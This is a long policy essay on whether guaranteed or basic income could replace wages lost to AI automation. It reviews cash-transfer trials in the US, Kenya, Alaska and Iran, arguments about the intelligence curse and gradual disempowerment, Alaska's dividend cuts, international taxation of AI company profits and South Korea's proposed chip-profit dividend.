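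In the best-known pilot, in Stockton, California, 131 people got $500 a month for two years. *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* (West and Castro, 2023) compared them with 200 people who did not get the payments. After one year, the share of recipients with full-time jobs had risen from 28% to 40%, while the comparison group's share had risen from 32% to 37%. The recipients' extra gain of seven percentage points amounts to only about nine people.

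Atlanta paid the same amount to 300 low-income residents. Mureithi (2026) reports in *Can political leadership help move guaranteed income from temporary pilots* that recipients were more than twice as likely as others to be able to cover an unexpected $400 expense, and that employment did not change. Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues (2024, *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income*) assigned 695 households in Compton, California, to payments averaging about $500 a month for two years. The households' income from other sources fell moderately, according to Vivalt and colleagues.

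Campaigners are more hopeful about this record. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) covers more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment. But it mixes randomised trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. People often apply for help when they have just lost a job, and many would have found another without the money, so only a comparison group can show what the payment did. Of the 30 randomised pilots, 26 had fewer than 500 recipients, too few to reliably detect a change of a few points. The four-point fall among 1,000 recipients in Texas and Illinois deserves more weight than the small average rise.

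### Payments to whole communities

All these trials paid scattered individuals or families, but in rural Kenya the charity GiveDirectly has been paying whole villages since 2018. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compares 295 villages, divided at random into four groups. In 44 villages, every adult gets $0.75 a day for 12 years. In another 80, every adult got the same daily amount for two years, and in 71, every adult got about $500 almost at once. The remaining 100 villages received nothing. The researchers surveyed households after roughly two years, when adults in all three paid groups had received about the same total.

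The villages with 12-year payments had 25% more non-farm businesses than the unpaid villages, and the combined profits of those businesses had nearly doubled. Total hours of work did not change, but people gave up wage work on other people's farms to run small shops, and local wages rose. Reports of depression fell substantially.

Two-year payments produced much smaller business gains than the 12-year promise, though those villages had received as much money by then. Someone who expects ten more years of income has a reason to save up for a shop and less to fear if it fails. The single large payment did as much for business as the 12-year promise because it covered startup costs, but it did less for mental health.

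The villages also offer rare evidence on prices. Banerjee and colleagues found no clear change in nearby markets, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful rise. A larger GiveDirectly trial, covering 653 villages, found an increase of only about 0.1%. Shopkeepers could bring in more goods from elsewhere, but the supply of land was fixed, and households in the paid villages reported that their land had gained more value than they had received in payments. Improvements to the land explain part of that gain, but some of it may reflect a belief that the villages had become better places to live, which resembles the worry about flats in Manhattan.

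Work became scarce during the pandemic. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic*, found that recipients had lost the extra income from their new businesses but still reported modestly less hunger, sickness and depression than people in villages that received no payments.

Kenya's results fit a wider pattern in poorer countries. A review of 115 studies finds that unconditional cash raised income, school enrolment, psychological well-being and even the amount of work people did (summarised in Knight, 2026, *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*).

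Two governments have paid nearly everyone for years. One of them, Alaska, paid a dividend of $1,606 per resident in 2019. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found in 2022 that the dividend did not change the share of people with jobs but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. They think some people cut their hours while others found work because residents spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants. The dividend is too small to live on, so these results are weak evidence of what a full income would do.

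Iran's payments were much larger. In December 2010 the government sharply cut its subsidies for fuel and bread and began paying almost every resident about $45 a month, close to 29% of the median household's income. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei studied the first years and found no general fall in work, though some people in their twenties worked less. The government fixed the payment in rials, and inflation, worsened by international sanctions, cut its value by more than half within about four years. Because the subsidy cuts, the sanctions and the payments all pushed up prices in the same few years, nobody can isolate the payments' own effect on inflation.

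### Why the results differ

| Programme | Size of payment | Promised for | Who got it | Change in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | 40% of household income | 3 years | Scattered individuals | Employment down 4 points |
| 1970s experiments | A family minimum, less part of earnings | Mostly 3 to 5 years | Scattered families | Wives' hours down 21% to 36%, husbands' work down 6% to 10% |
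| Finland | No extra money until recipients found work | 2 years | Scattered unemployed people | 1.5 more days in the first year |
| Kenya, long-term | About 60% of household income | 12 years | Whole villages | Total hours unchanged |
| Alaska | $1,606 a person in 2019 | No end date | Nearly everyone | Employment unchanged, more part-time work |
| Iran | 29% of median household income | No end date | Nearly everyone | No general fall |

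Payment size alone cannot explain the pattern, since the payment in Kenya was the largest relative to income and total work there did not fall. How poor the recipients are matters more. A Kenyan household that has gone hungry may have no stock, no savings and no way to borrow, so cash lets it take up profitable work it could not do before. An American on a low income usually has a job with fixed hours and rent to pay, and extra money mostly buys comfort or time. In *How Effective Is (More) Money*, Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues gave poor Americans a single payment of $500 or $2,000. Recipients spent more but reported no improvement in their finances, mental state or health.

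Whether people keep the payment when they earn more also matters for how much they work. In the 1970s experiments, people lost part of the payment as they earned more, and work fell the most. In Finland, people who would previously have lost benefits by earning more could keep the payment, and they worked about as much as before.

Short trials may understate how much a permanent income would affect work, because few people would leave a career for a three-year payment. They may also overstate it, because people who want to study or rest will do so while the money lasts. In Texas and Illinois, the employment gap between recipients and the comparison group narrowed towards the end, as recipients began looking for jobs.

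When everyone is paid, their spending also creates work for neighbours, which offsets some of the work that others give up. A trial that pays one person on a street in Dallas cannot measure this effect.

### From a supplement to a replacement

Unconditional cash does not make most people stop working, and they spend it on rent, food and transport. Both findings should hold in a national scheme. In the earlier cost example, the three poorest fifths gain $1.11 trillion a year from a $1,000 monthly payment. If they cut their earnings by 28 cents for each dollar gained, they would earn about $310 billion less, or 1% of GDP, a loss small enough that a modest basic income could still be workable.

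These results don't include the effect of a tax to fund the payments. Donors or existing revenue funded the trials, so no recipient faced a higher tax rate because of them, except in the 1970s trials, which withdrew payments as earnings rose. A high income costing 25% of GDP would raise the modest scheme's 15% income tax to about 38%, on top of existing taxes. New Jersey tested rates in that range, and work fell far more there than in Texas. The tax would also apply to everybody, not just a few hundred poor families. The comparison is rough, because the New Jersey families had low wages and a guaranteed income, but it gives a better warning than trials with no tax.

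The trials cannot show how a national programme would affect prices either. In Kenya, the money came from abroad and the goods from neighbouring districts. A country that paid all its residents would have no such districts to draw on, so it would need imports or robots to meet the extra demand without raising prices.

The largest difference is that the participants still had jobs to go to. People in the Texas and Illinois comparison group averaged about $33,500 a year in individual income. For somebody who lost all of it, $1,000 a month would replace about 36%. Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* argues that cash helps most during disruptions such as job loss. That is encouraging for the early stages of automation, but the people it describes could expect to work again.

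The most disputed finding in these studies, that recipients work fewer hours, would stop mattering if work disappeared, because society loses something only if machines could not produce what those hours did. It would still matter during the transition, when a payment to everyone would also encourage the builders and nurses' aides who become scarce in Anthropic's extreme scenario to work less.

### Whether income can replace the purpose of work

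Many people object that a cheque cannot give anyone a sense of purpose. The classic evidence comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed around 1930. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that the villagers had unlimited free time but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many books from the library, although it had stopped charging for loans. Jahoda later argued that, besides income, a job gives people a structure to the day, regular contact with others, a shared goal and a place in society.

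Larger studies support the point. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed German workers through job losses and found in 1998 that unemployment made people much less satisfied with life, and that the lost income explained only a small part of the fall. In an experiment in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues gave some of 745 refugees a simple paid job, others the same money without the job, and the rest neither. The job improved people's mental state far more than the money alone did, and 66% of the workers agreed to continue for a short time without pay. The camps offered little else to do, so the result may exaggerate the value of a job to people who have more ways to spend their time.

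One reply is that unemployment hurts mainly because other people are working. Andrew Clark found in British data that unemployed men were less unhappy where more people around them were unemployed too. In Germany, long-term unemployed people became much happier when they reached retirement, though their income and daily lives hardly changed. The difference was that society no longer expected them to work. If nobody had to work, the shame of not having a job might go away. Recipients in Texas and Illinois were about four percentage points more likely than the comparison group to report a disability that limited their work, and Vivalt and colleagues suggest that some may have been looking for an acceptable reason not to have a job.

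Marienthal counts against this reply, because most families there lost their work together and the village still sank into apathy. But the villagers were also desperately poor and their benefits were running out, whereas supporters of a universal income propose a secure one. Researchers have not yet studied a whole community that was without work but comfortable and sure of staying comfortable.

Supporters also say that people freed from jobs would care for relatives, learn and volunteer. The trials only partly support this. Women in Manitoba became more sociable, but recipients in Texas and Illinois spent no more time on childcare or self-improvement. They chose to work two hours less a week, and Vivalt and colleagues argue that policymakers should respect how highly people value that time. That choice is still very different from losing a job one wanted to keep.

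The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that payments would be enough, but not to withhold them from people whose jobs have gone, who would then have neither income nor purpose. One possible addition is a guaranteed job. In 2020 the Austrian employment service offered one to long-term unemployed residents of the municipality that includes Marienthal. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants gained income, social contact and a more structured day. Such a scheme needs tasks that people can believe are useful, which would be harder to find if machines could do all of them better.

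## Whether payments would last if people's work were no longer needed

Most of the cash trials ran for only a few years. An income that replaced wages would have to last for the rest of people's lives, through recessions and changes of government. Several writers on AI doubt that it would last, because they think governments share wealth mainly with people whose work they need.

### Where bargaining power comes from

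Companies need workers and must pay them enough to stay. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can therefore demand something in return, and can strike, emigrate or refuse orders if they don't get it.

Suppose a government collects $100, of which $75 comes from taxes on work, roughly the proportion in the United States. If it neglects the schools and earnings fall by a fifth, it loses $15. If machines did nearly all the work and taxes on people's work raised only $5, the same neglect would cost it $1. A government that cared only about revenue would then raise more by spending the school budget on power stations to run the machines.

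Soldiers can also refuse to act against the public. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted to seize the Russian parliament, but elite troops refused to storm the building, and the coup collapsed. Robot soldiers that followed every order would remove that obstacle.

People would still have the vote after AI had taken over their work, but payments would last only if those who controlled the machines and the security forces kept obeying election results.

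*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites a historical study suggesting that technology has shifted this balance before. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford the best weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Trammell and Ho mention a similar explanation for modern democracy, in which industry gave elites a reason to educate workers and brought workers together in cities, which made it easier for them to organise and strike for the vote.

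### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine compare a country with AGI to a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing its people's work. Economists have long noticed that many resource-rich countries have poor populations and bad governments, a pattern they call the resource curse. This is partly because rulers can get rich without educated, healthy or free citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies the same incentive to neglect people, which they call the intelligence curse.

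Drago and Laine think AI could be worse than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, and even an oil state needs people to run its ministries and army. AI keeps improving and could do those jobs too. Some people answer that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that the government would still have no economic reason to pay for the schools.

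They also expect competition between countries to undermine a basic income. The tax would fall largely on AI companies, so a country that paid its people generously could fall behind one that let the companies reinvest everything. Under Korinek and Lockwood's harvest model, if one country takes 4% of its AI capital each year for its people and a rival with the same returns takes nothing, the rival will have about 2.8 times as much capital after 25 years. Rich countries already tax at very different rates without the low-tax ones dominating the others, but those differences have never led to a growth gap of four percentage points a year.

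### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone seizes power. It distinguishes explicit influence over institutions, such as voting and choosing what to buy, from the implicit influence people have because institutions cannot run without them. Companies and governments would replace people with AI because it was cheaper or faster, and those that refused would lose out to competitors. Elections might continue, but officials would rely on AI to write laws, interpret them and suppress unrest.

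In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live well on payments or investments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich, because AI systems and their owners outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Kulveit and colleagues think a basic income could even weaken people's political position. It would replace lost wages by making people depend more on the state, just as the state came to depend less on them. A government that now needs its people's taxes would instead control their income. It could threaten to stop critics' payments, and they could no longer threaten to withhold taxes in return.

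The government might depend on AI companies instead of workers. Dorrell notes in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that a state which funds payments from the profits of large technology companies may start to respond to a narrower group of corporate interests. If three companies each provided a sixth of government revenue, any one of them could put that share at risk by threatening to leave.

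*The Intelligence Curse* and *Gradual Disempowerment* both describe a default path, not a certainty. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If robots stayed clumsy for decades, builders, nurses and soldiers would keep their bargaining power and could use it to help relatives who had lost office jobs.

### How well the oil states fit

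Drago and Laine's most useful comparison comes from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept most of the money.

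Resource income therefore does not determine how a government treats its people. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt. Oman's ruler was fighting a rebellion in the south until the mid-1970s. This supports the idea that payments depend on people's bargaining power. Drago and Laine expect that autocrats with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones will have much less to fear from a revolt and will be able to cancel welfare they had granted under pressure.

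They also cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, where 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite minerals worth over $24 trillion, but this example is weaker. Those minerals are still in the ground, so they bring the government no income, and decades of war explain much of the poverty.

Scholars also disagree about whether the resource curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800, and found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil or minerals did not make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, once governments had taken control of the industry from foreign companies.

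Norway is the best-known exception. It was a stable democracy with capable, mostly honest officials before it found oil, and it has since shared the wealth widely. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. They think few countries could follow Norway's path, because few are as well governed. However, several of the countries most likely to lead in AI are long-established democracies, so Norway may be a better guide to their future than Equatorial Guinea.

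Norway is only a partial test because it still needs its people. Oil provides only about 30% of government revenue, and most Norwegians work and pay tax. Qatar comes closer to a state that can do without its citizens' labour, since they are only about a tenth of the population and foreign workers do most of the jobs. Citizens pay no income tax and receive free healthcare and well-paid public posts, but they have little say over the government, a position similar to relative disempowerment. The foreign workers produce much of the wealth but get none of these privileges, so doing useful work is not enough to secure a share either.

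### Why payments might last anyway

Trammell and Ho think the pessimistic view may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour employers do not value highly, especially the old and the disabled. Social Security and Medicare alone cost the United States nearly as much as paying every adult $1,000 a month would.

Public support for retired people may last partly because they paid in while they worked and younger voters expect to grow old themselves. Neither reason applies to people who have never been able to work, yet rich democracies support them too, though usually less generously. But most adults in these countries are still useful to employers and the state, and workers can defend their parents' pensions. Nobody has tested whether payments would last if almost everyone received them and a few owners paid for them.

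Trammell and Ho also argue that a rule can last if people who break it expect punishment. Suppose ten people own all the robots and each pays $1 million a year in tax. If one of them stops paying, the other nine support a court that fines that owner $3 million, because they know that anyone who refused to support it would be punished too. No owner then gains by being the only one to stop paying, even if all ten dislike the tax.

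This protects the payment against one rebellious owner but not against all ten agreeing to abolish the tax. Each would save $1 million, and nobody would be left to punish them. Someone outside the group has to prevent that agreement, such as voters who control the government or officials who refuse to go along with it.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, thinks governments could well remain strong enough. Rival AI companies might balance one another, so that no coalition could overthrow the state, or the government might control many AI systems itself. Voters might also lose patience with wealth inequality once economic growth no longer depended on rich people. He therefore suggests worrying less about passing a wealth tax now than about keeping the government democratic. One step would be to check whether AI systems are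 instructed to obey the company or the government when the two conflict. But a system that always obeyed the government would be dangerous if the government stopped answering to voters.

### From philanthropy to kill switches

Trammell and Ho's ranking by control over capital also includes options below and above basic income, state funds and individual shares. The lowest is a "philanthropic equilibrium", in which rich owners cooperate with one another only if each makes a yearly gift to everybody else. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this. The highest is shares combined with "kill switches", devices that let each person shut down or even destroy a particular piece of equipment.

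| Arrangement | What people control | What it protects against | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | Poverty, while owners stay generous | Owners can change their minds |
| Basic income | Votes on taxes and payments | Poverty, while the government answers to voters | A government can cut it, and companies can move away |
| State fund | Shares that officials manage | Companies that move abroad, since the fund still owns its shares | Politicians can redirect the returns |
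| Individual capital | Shares in each person's name | A government that redirects the returns of a common fund | People may sell, and small shareholders rarely act together |
| Capital with kill switches | Shares and the machines themselves | Owners or officials who ignore everyone's legal rights | Accidents, sabotage and blackmail |

A kill switch is meant to replace the strike. People who no longer work at a factory could still stop it by switching off its robots. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that putting destruction devices on critical infrastructure would carry immense risks. If one person could shut down a power station, they could hold a city to ransom. If it took a million people acting together, the switch would work more like a strike but would be harder to organise.

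A government or company could also confiscate a switch, change its software or build new robots without one, whereas nobody can take away a worker's ability to stay at home. The switches would protect people only if they covered most of the machines that mattered, including those the police and army used.

People who received cash could buy shares, bonds or a small farm with it. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand out capital anyway, one of which is that many people would save too little because they are used to relying on their work and the state. Someone who invested $5,000 of their basic income every year at a 15% return would have about $512,000 after 20 years, while a neighbour who spent it all would have nothing if the payments stopped.

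Another reason is that widespread ownership benefits people besides the owners. If a handful of people controlled most of the robots, they could use them to dominate politics, so each person who holds some capital makes everyone else a little safer. Individuals have little reason to consider that benefit when deciding whether to save. The last reason is that a large fund can buy stakes in private companies that small savers cannot reach, and can vote on behalf of millions of people. This favours a state fund over individual accounts, though a state fund would return power to officials.

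### How Alaska cut its dividend

Alaska has the longest record of a broad cash payment from a publicly owned fund, and its politicians have cut the payment even though voters had jobs and full political rights. The state constitution protects the Permanent Fund's capital, but an ordinary law created the dividend. The law's formula pays out 10.5% of the fund's net income over the last five years, slightly more than half of an average year's income, in equal shares to eligible residents.

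Legislators followed the formula until 2016. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut that year's dividend money from $1.362 billion to $695.65 million. One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the constitution allowed the formula to pay out automatically. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The constitution generally forbids reserving state revenue for a special purpose, because its framers wanted each legislature to control spending. The court held that voters had made an exception in 1976 for money going into the fund, but not for income coming out. The dividend therefore needs a new appropriation every year, which the governor can veto.

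The formula is still in the law, but legislators now choose the amount:

| Year | What the formula would have paid | What residents received | Share of formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About $2,000 | $1,022 | 51% |
| 2017 | Over $2,300 | $1,100 | 48% |
| 2023 | About $3,800 | $1,312 | 35% |
| 2026 | Over $3,650 | $1,200 | 33% |

The latest dividend debate, in 2026, was typical. *First the House budget had no PFD* (Sabbatini, 2026) reports that the first draft of the 2026 budget contained no dividend, as a placeholder. A committee then voted 6–5 for the full formula, which would have cost $2.47 billion. Most of the money would have come from a reserve that legislators can tap only with a three-quarters vote, and the committee's leaders said there were not enough votes. In April the full House settled on $1,500, according to KMXT's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund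 dividend* (2026). In September the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) listed the final amount as $1,200, including $200 of energy relief. Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed the full formula in all eight of his budgets, and legislators rejected it every time.

They had a reason to do so, because the fund now pays for 50% to 60% of state operations in an ordinary year, as the Juneau Empire reports, and a bigger dividend leaves less for schools and roads. But legislators had other ways to raise money. The Juneau Empire described proposals to reduce a tax credit for oil companies, worth more than $400 million a year, and to extend the corporate income tax to a privately held oil company, worth about $140 million. Together these would have paid for roughly $830 per recipient.

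Cutting the dividend was easier than taxing companies, but it took a larger share of income from poor families than from rich ones. In 2017, a family of four received about $4,800 less than the formula would have given them. That was 16% of income for a family earning $30,000 and 1.6% for one earning $300,000.

Still, the state has never skipped a dividend. The payment rose in the election years of 2022, 2024 and 2026 and fell in 2023 and 2025, which suggests that politicians fear voters enough to keep paying something. People without wages would fight harder for a payment they lived on, but a cut of two-thirds would also do them far more damage. Alaska's experience is a warning about ordinary budget politics, but it does not test the intelligence curse, because Alaskans never lost their economic importance.

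### What the law can protect

Restrictions on selling future payments or borrowing against them protect recipients from lenders and from their own short-term needs. US law already stops people from pledging their future Social Security payments. Without such a rule, a lender who wanted a 20% return would pay about $60,000 for the right to someone's next 40 years of $12,000 payments. If the recipient spent that money at $12,000 a year, it would run out after five years, leaving nothing for the other 35. But the ban would also prevent people from raising a lump sum against their payments to fund a business or an emergency operation, and it wouldn't stop the government from cutting the payments.

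A trust offers some protection against officials because the trustees hold assets for named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse the money. Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet Nation, sued in 1996 on behalf of several hundred thousand Native Americans over accounts in which the federal government held income from their land. The government agreed to a $3.4 billion settlement in 2009. The case shows that beneficiaries can win against a government, but someone who relied on monthly payments for food could not wait 13 years. Trustees whom voters cannot easily remove may also invest badly or serve their own interests.

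A constitutional entitlement would be stronger than an ordinary law, but Alaska's legislators have repeatedly declined to create one for the state's Permanent Fund dividend (PFD). The Senate voted 14–6 against advancing a guarantee (Juneau Empire, *Senate votes down amendment to protect the PFD in the Constitution*), and the House rejected another in 2024 (Alaska Public Media, *Alaska House rejects constitutional amendment guaranteeing formula-based PFD*, 2024). The governor proposed another amendment in January 2026. An opinion article in the Peninsula Clarion, *Alaska House makes the right decision on constitutionally guaranteed PFD*, argues that a guarantee would rank the dividend above education, public safety and every other need.

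Illinois's constitution bars the state from reducing public employees' pensions, and in 2015 its supreme court struck down a law that would have done so. The pensioners kept their money, but pension costs now take roughly a fifth of the state's general budget. A constitutional guarantee can also fail when a higher law overrides it. Michigan's constitution protected pensions too, but after Detroit went bankrupt in 2013, a federal judge allowed the city to cut its retired general workers' pensions by 4.5%.

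A guarantee could lock in a share of income instead of a fixed sum, which would reduce the conflict with other spending. One proposal in Alaska would give 25% of the money drawn from the fund to residents and 75% to public services. The dividend would be roughly $1,500 at present, and both parts would rise and fall with the fund. For a national guaranteed income financed by AI, the equivalent would be a fixed share of tax revenue or GDP.

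At the federal level, an amendment needs the support of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so a payment guaranteed by one would be very hard to create and equally hard to abolish. But courts have no army, and the guarantee would work only as long as the government obeyed their rulings. It would protect people well from a legislature trying to balance its budget, but a government with robot police could ignore the courts and enforce whatever it decided. People would have more power to win an amendment while they could still strike and the state still relied on their taxes. Trammell and Ho expect technology to create new ways of sharing control, but they likewise warn that the number that are politically possible may begin to shrink.

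## People outside the countries where AI companies are based

Unlike Alaskans, who could vote against the politicians who cut their dividend, a call-centre worker in Manila has no vote in the United States and cannot stop an American data centre by going on strike. If AI moves that worker's income to American shareholders, any compensation has to come from taxes the Philippine government can collect or from Americans who choose to give it.

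### One lost contract

The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). At that rate, a call centre with 1,000 staff earns about $21 million a year. Suppose its only client is an American bank, which replaces it with a US company's AI model for $5 million a year. With plausible guesses for the call centre's costs, the money moves like this:

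| Who gets the money each year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Filipino workers | $9 million | $0 |
| Philippine landlords, power companies and other suppliers | $9 million | $0 |
| The call centre's owners | $3 million | $0 |
| The AI company and its suppliers | $0 | $5 million |
| The American bank, as extra profit | $0 | $16 million |

Before the switch, the Philippine government might collect about $2 million in tax on the workers' pay, their shopping and the call centre's profit, or less if it has granted the call centre a tax holiday, as it does for many exporters. Afterwards it collects nothing. The US government can collect a little from the AI company and up to $3.4 million on the bank's extra profit, though less if competition forces the bank to cut its fees.

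This has not yet happened on a large scale. The Straits Times reports that Philippine contact centres added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025. But the industry has cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, and Ammachchi (2026) finds in *The Philippine Paradox* that export revenue is still rising while job growth slows. In Kenya, about 2.5 million people work in occupations with high or significant exposure to AI, according to Capital FM's *AI could hollow out Kenya’s white-collar ladder as 2.5m jobs face disruption* (2026).

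Poor countries can also lose income when AI takes their emigrants' jobs. A study summarised by the Windfall Trust finds that jobs in developing countries are less exposed to AI, but that money sent home by workers abroad raises the exposure of poor countries with many emigrants. Filipinos overseas sent home more than $34 billion in 2024, nearly as much as the Philippines earns from outsourcing.

### Who may tax the profit

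Governments tax the profits of companies based in their country (residence taxation) and the profits that foreign companies earn there (source taxation). Most tax treaties allow source taxation of ordinary business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" in the country, such as an office or factory. An AI company can serve a whole country over the internet without one.

Looser rules would not help the Philippines recover the $21 million, because the bank and the AI company are both American. It can tax only the AI that people and firms in the country buy. Since 2025 it has charged foreign sellers of digital services 12% VAT.

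Some countries also tax the revenue that foreign technology companies earn from local users, even if the companies have no office there. Britain's digital services tax takes 2% of the revenue that search engines, social media and online marketplaces earn from British users, but Parliament wrote it before chatbots became popular, and it does not clearly cover the sale of AI models. Kenya assumes that 10% of a foreign digital company's Kenyan revenue is profit and taxes that profit at 30%, so it collects 3% of revenue. The US government regards such taxes as discrimination against American firms. India abolished the last of its digital levies in April 2025, and Canada dropped its tax that June after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

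The global minimum tax applies to groups with revenue of at least €750 million and aims to make them pay 15% wherever they book their profits. If a subsidiary in Bermuda pays 5%, Bermuda can collect the missing 10 percentage points. If Bermuda doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect them, and failing that, other countries where the group operates. In January 2026 the countries that negotiate these rules through the OECD agreed to exempt American groups from all of these top-up taxes except the one charged where the profit is booked, on the grounds that the United States has its own tax on foreign profits.

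The exemption costs Kenya little, since the rules would have divided any leftover top-up tax according to where a group has staff and buildings. Most of the money goes to places that already attract profits. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls from the tax.

An earlier plan, known as Pillar One, would have given more to the countries where customers live. For companies with more than €20 billion in revenue, each country could have taxed:

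25% × (profit − 10% of revenue) × the country's share of sales

Take an AI company with $50 billion in revenue and $15 billion in profit, $100 million of whose sales are in Kenya. Its profit above the 10% threshold is $10 billion, and a quarter of that is $2.5 billion. Kenya has 0.2% of the sales, so it could tax $5 million of profit. At Kenya's 30% rate, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Kenya's revenue from $100 million of AI sales |
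|---|---|
| Ordinary profit tax, with no office in Kenya | $0 |
| Global minimum tax | $0 |
| Pillar One, which never took effect | $1.5 million |
| Kenya's 3% tax on foreign digital companies | $3 million |
| VAT at 16% | Up to $16 million |

Kenyan customers would bear most of the VAT, and businesses could reclaim much of it. The 3% tax would raise about five cents per Kenyan. Even if AI sales grew enormously, such a tax could not make up for a shrinking export industry. If AI took a quarter of the Philippine outsourcing industry's revenue, the country would lose $10 billion a year. To collect that much from a 3% tax, the Philippines would need AI sales of $333 billion, about two-thirds of its GDP.

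Two sets of negotiations could change the rules. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that the countries in the OECD's tax forum have asked it to plan further work on the digital economy. The United Nations is drafting a tax convention, and Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reports that some governments want it to require countries to rewrite their existing treaties to match. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, walked out of the UN talks in February 2025, so it may not be bound by the result.

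### South Korea's citizens' dividend

South Korea is in a much stronger position than Kenya because it makes the memory chips that AI needs. *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?* (Jung, 2026) reports that the government expects Samsung Electronics and SK hynix to pay about 125 trillion won ($82 billion) in corporate tax in 2027, at least 100 trillion won more than in 2025. Divided equally, the increase would be about 1.9 million won (nearly $1,300) per resident.

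On 11 May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, suggested on Facebook that the country should return some of this money to citizens as a "national dividend". AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing* traces the idea to Norway's oil fund. The Asia Business Daily's *Was Kim Yongbeom's "AI National Dividend" the Cause of the KOSPI Plunge?* describes the post as closer to a set of principles than a plan for cash payments. The post listed possible uses, including start-up money for young people, a rural basic income, pensions and education accounts.

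The next day the Kospi, South Korea's main share index, fell by as much as 5.1%. Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026) reports that the index recovered some of the loss after Kim explained that he wanted to use extra revenue from existing taxes, not impose a new one. The post probably wasn't the only cause, since shares had opened higher that morning, hours after it appeared, and investors were also worried about American inflation and instability in the Middle East. The opposition leader compared the idea to communism, and the president's office called it a personal opinion.

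President Lee Jae Myung was more sympathetic, telling The Economist that a form of basic income could be a very useful option. But he distinguished extra tax revenue from company profits. He warned in June that "companies will flee Korea" if Korea alone made them share their profits with the public (Yi, 2026, *President urges prudent approach on sharing excess corporate gains*). He called for international discussion instead.

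In August the South Korean government chose to save and invest the money. Business Standard's *South Korea plans chip windfall fund to back youth, AI investment* (2026) describes a "Future Response Fund" that would take tax revenue above a benchmark based on the past decade's growth. The fund would spend the money on AI, regional development, and jobs and housing for young people, and keep some for years when revenue falls. Kim Yong-beom had resigned by September.

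Kim Min-seok, chairman of the ruling Democratic Party, recently revived the dividend in a smaller form, proposing a "K-Bonus" because household incomes fell by 2.1% after inflation in the third quarter, even as chip profits soared. In *Chip boom, shrinking incomes*, the journalist Kim (2026) reports estimates that a fifth of the fund's planned spending for 2027 could pay about 150,000 won ($114) per person. Staff in Samsung's memory division may each receive a bonus 4,000 times as large this year. Rhie Sang-min, a fiscal researcher, says officials are allowed to move a fifth of the money only between existing programmes, so parliament would have to pass an extra budget to fund the bonus. The opposition calls the idea a bid for votes and says it would feed inflation while the central bank is raising interest rates.

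South Korea has identified who would pay, which most American promises leave open, but it has not set an amount or a starting date. The revenue also depends on the price of memory chips, which has crashed several times.

### What other governments say

Europe's main response has been to build its own AI industry. Hajdari reports in *Public ownership of AI?* that the European Commission wants to triple data-centre capacity within seven years and keep American cloud companies out of the most sensitive government contracts, and that Britain has set up a £500 million fund to invest in domestic AI firms. The fund comes to about £7 per resident and pays no dividend to citizens.

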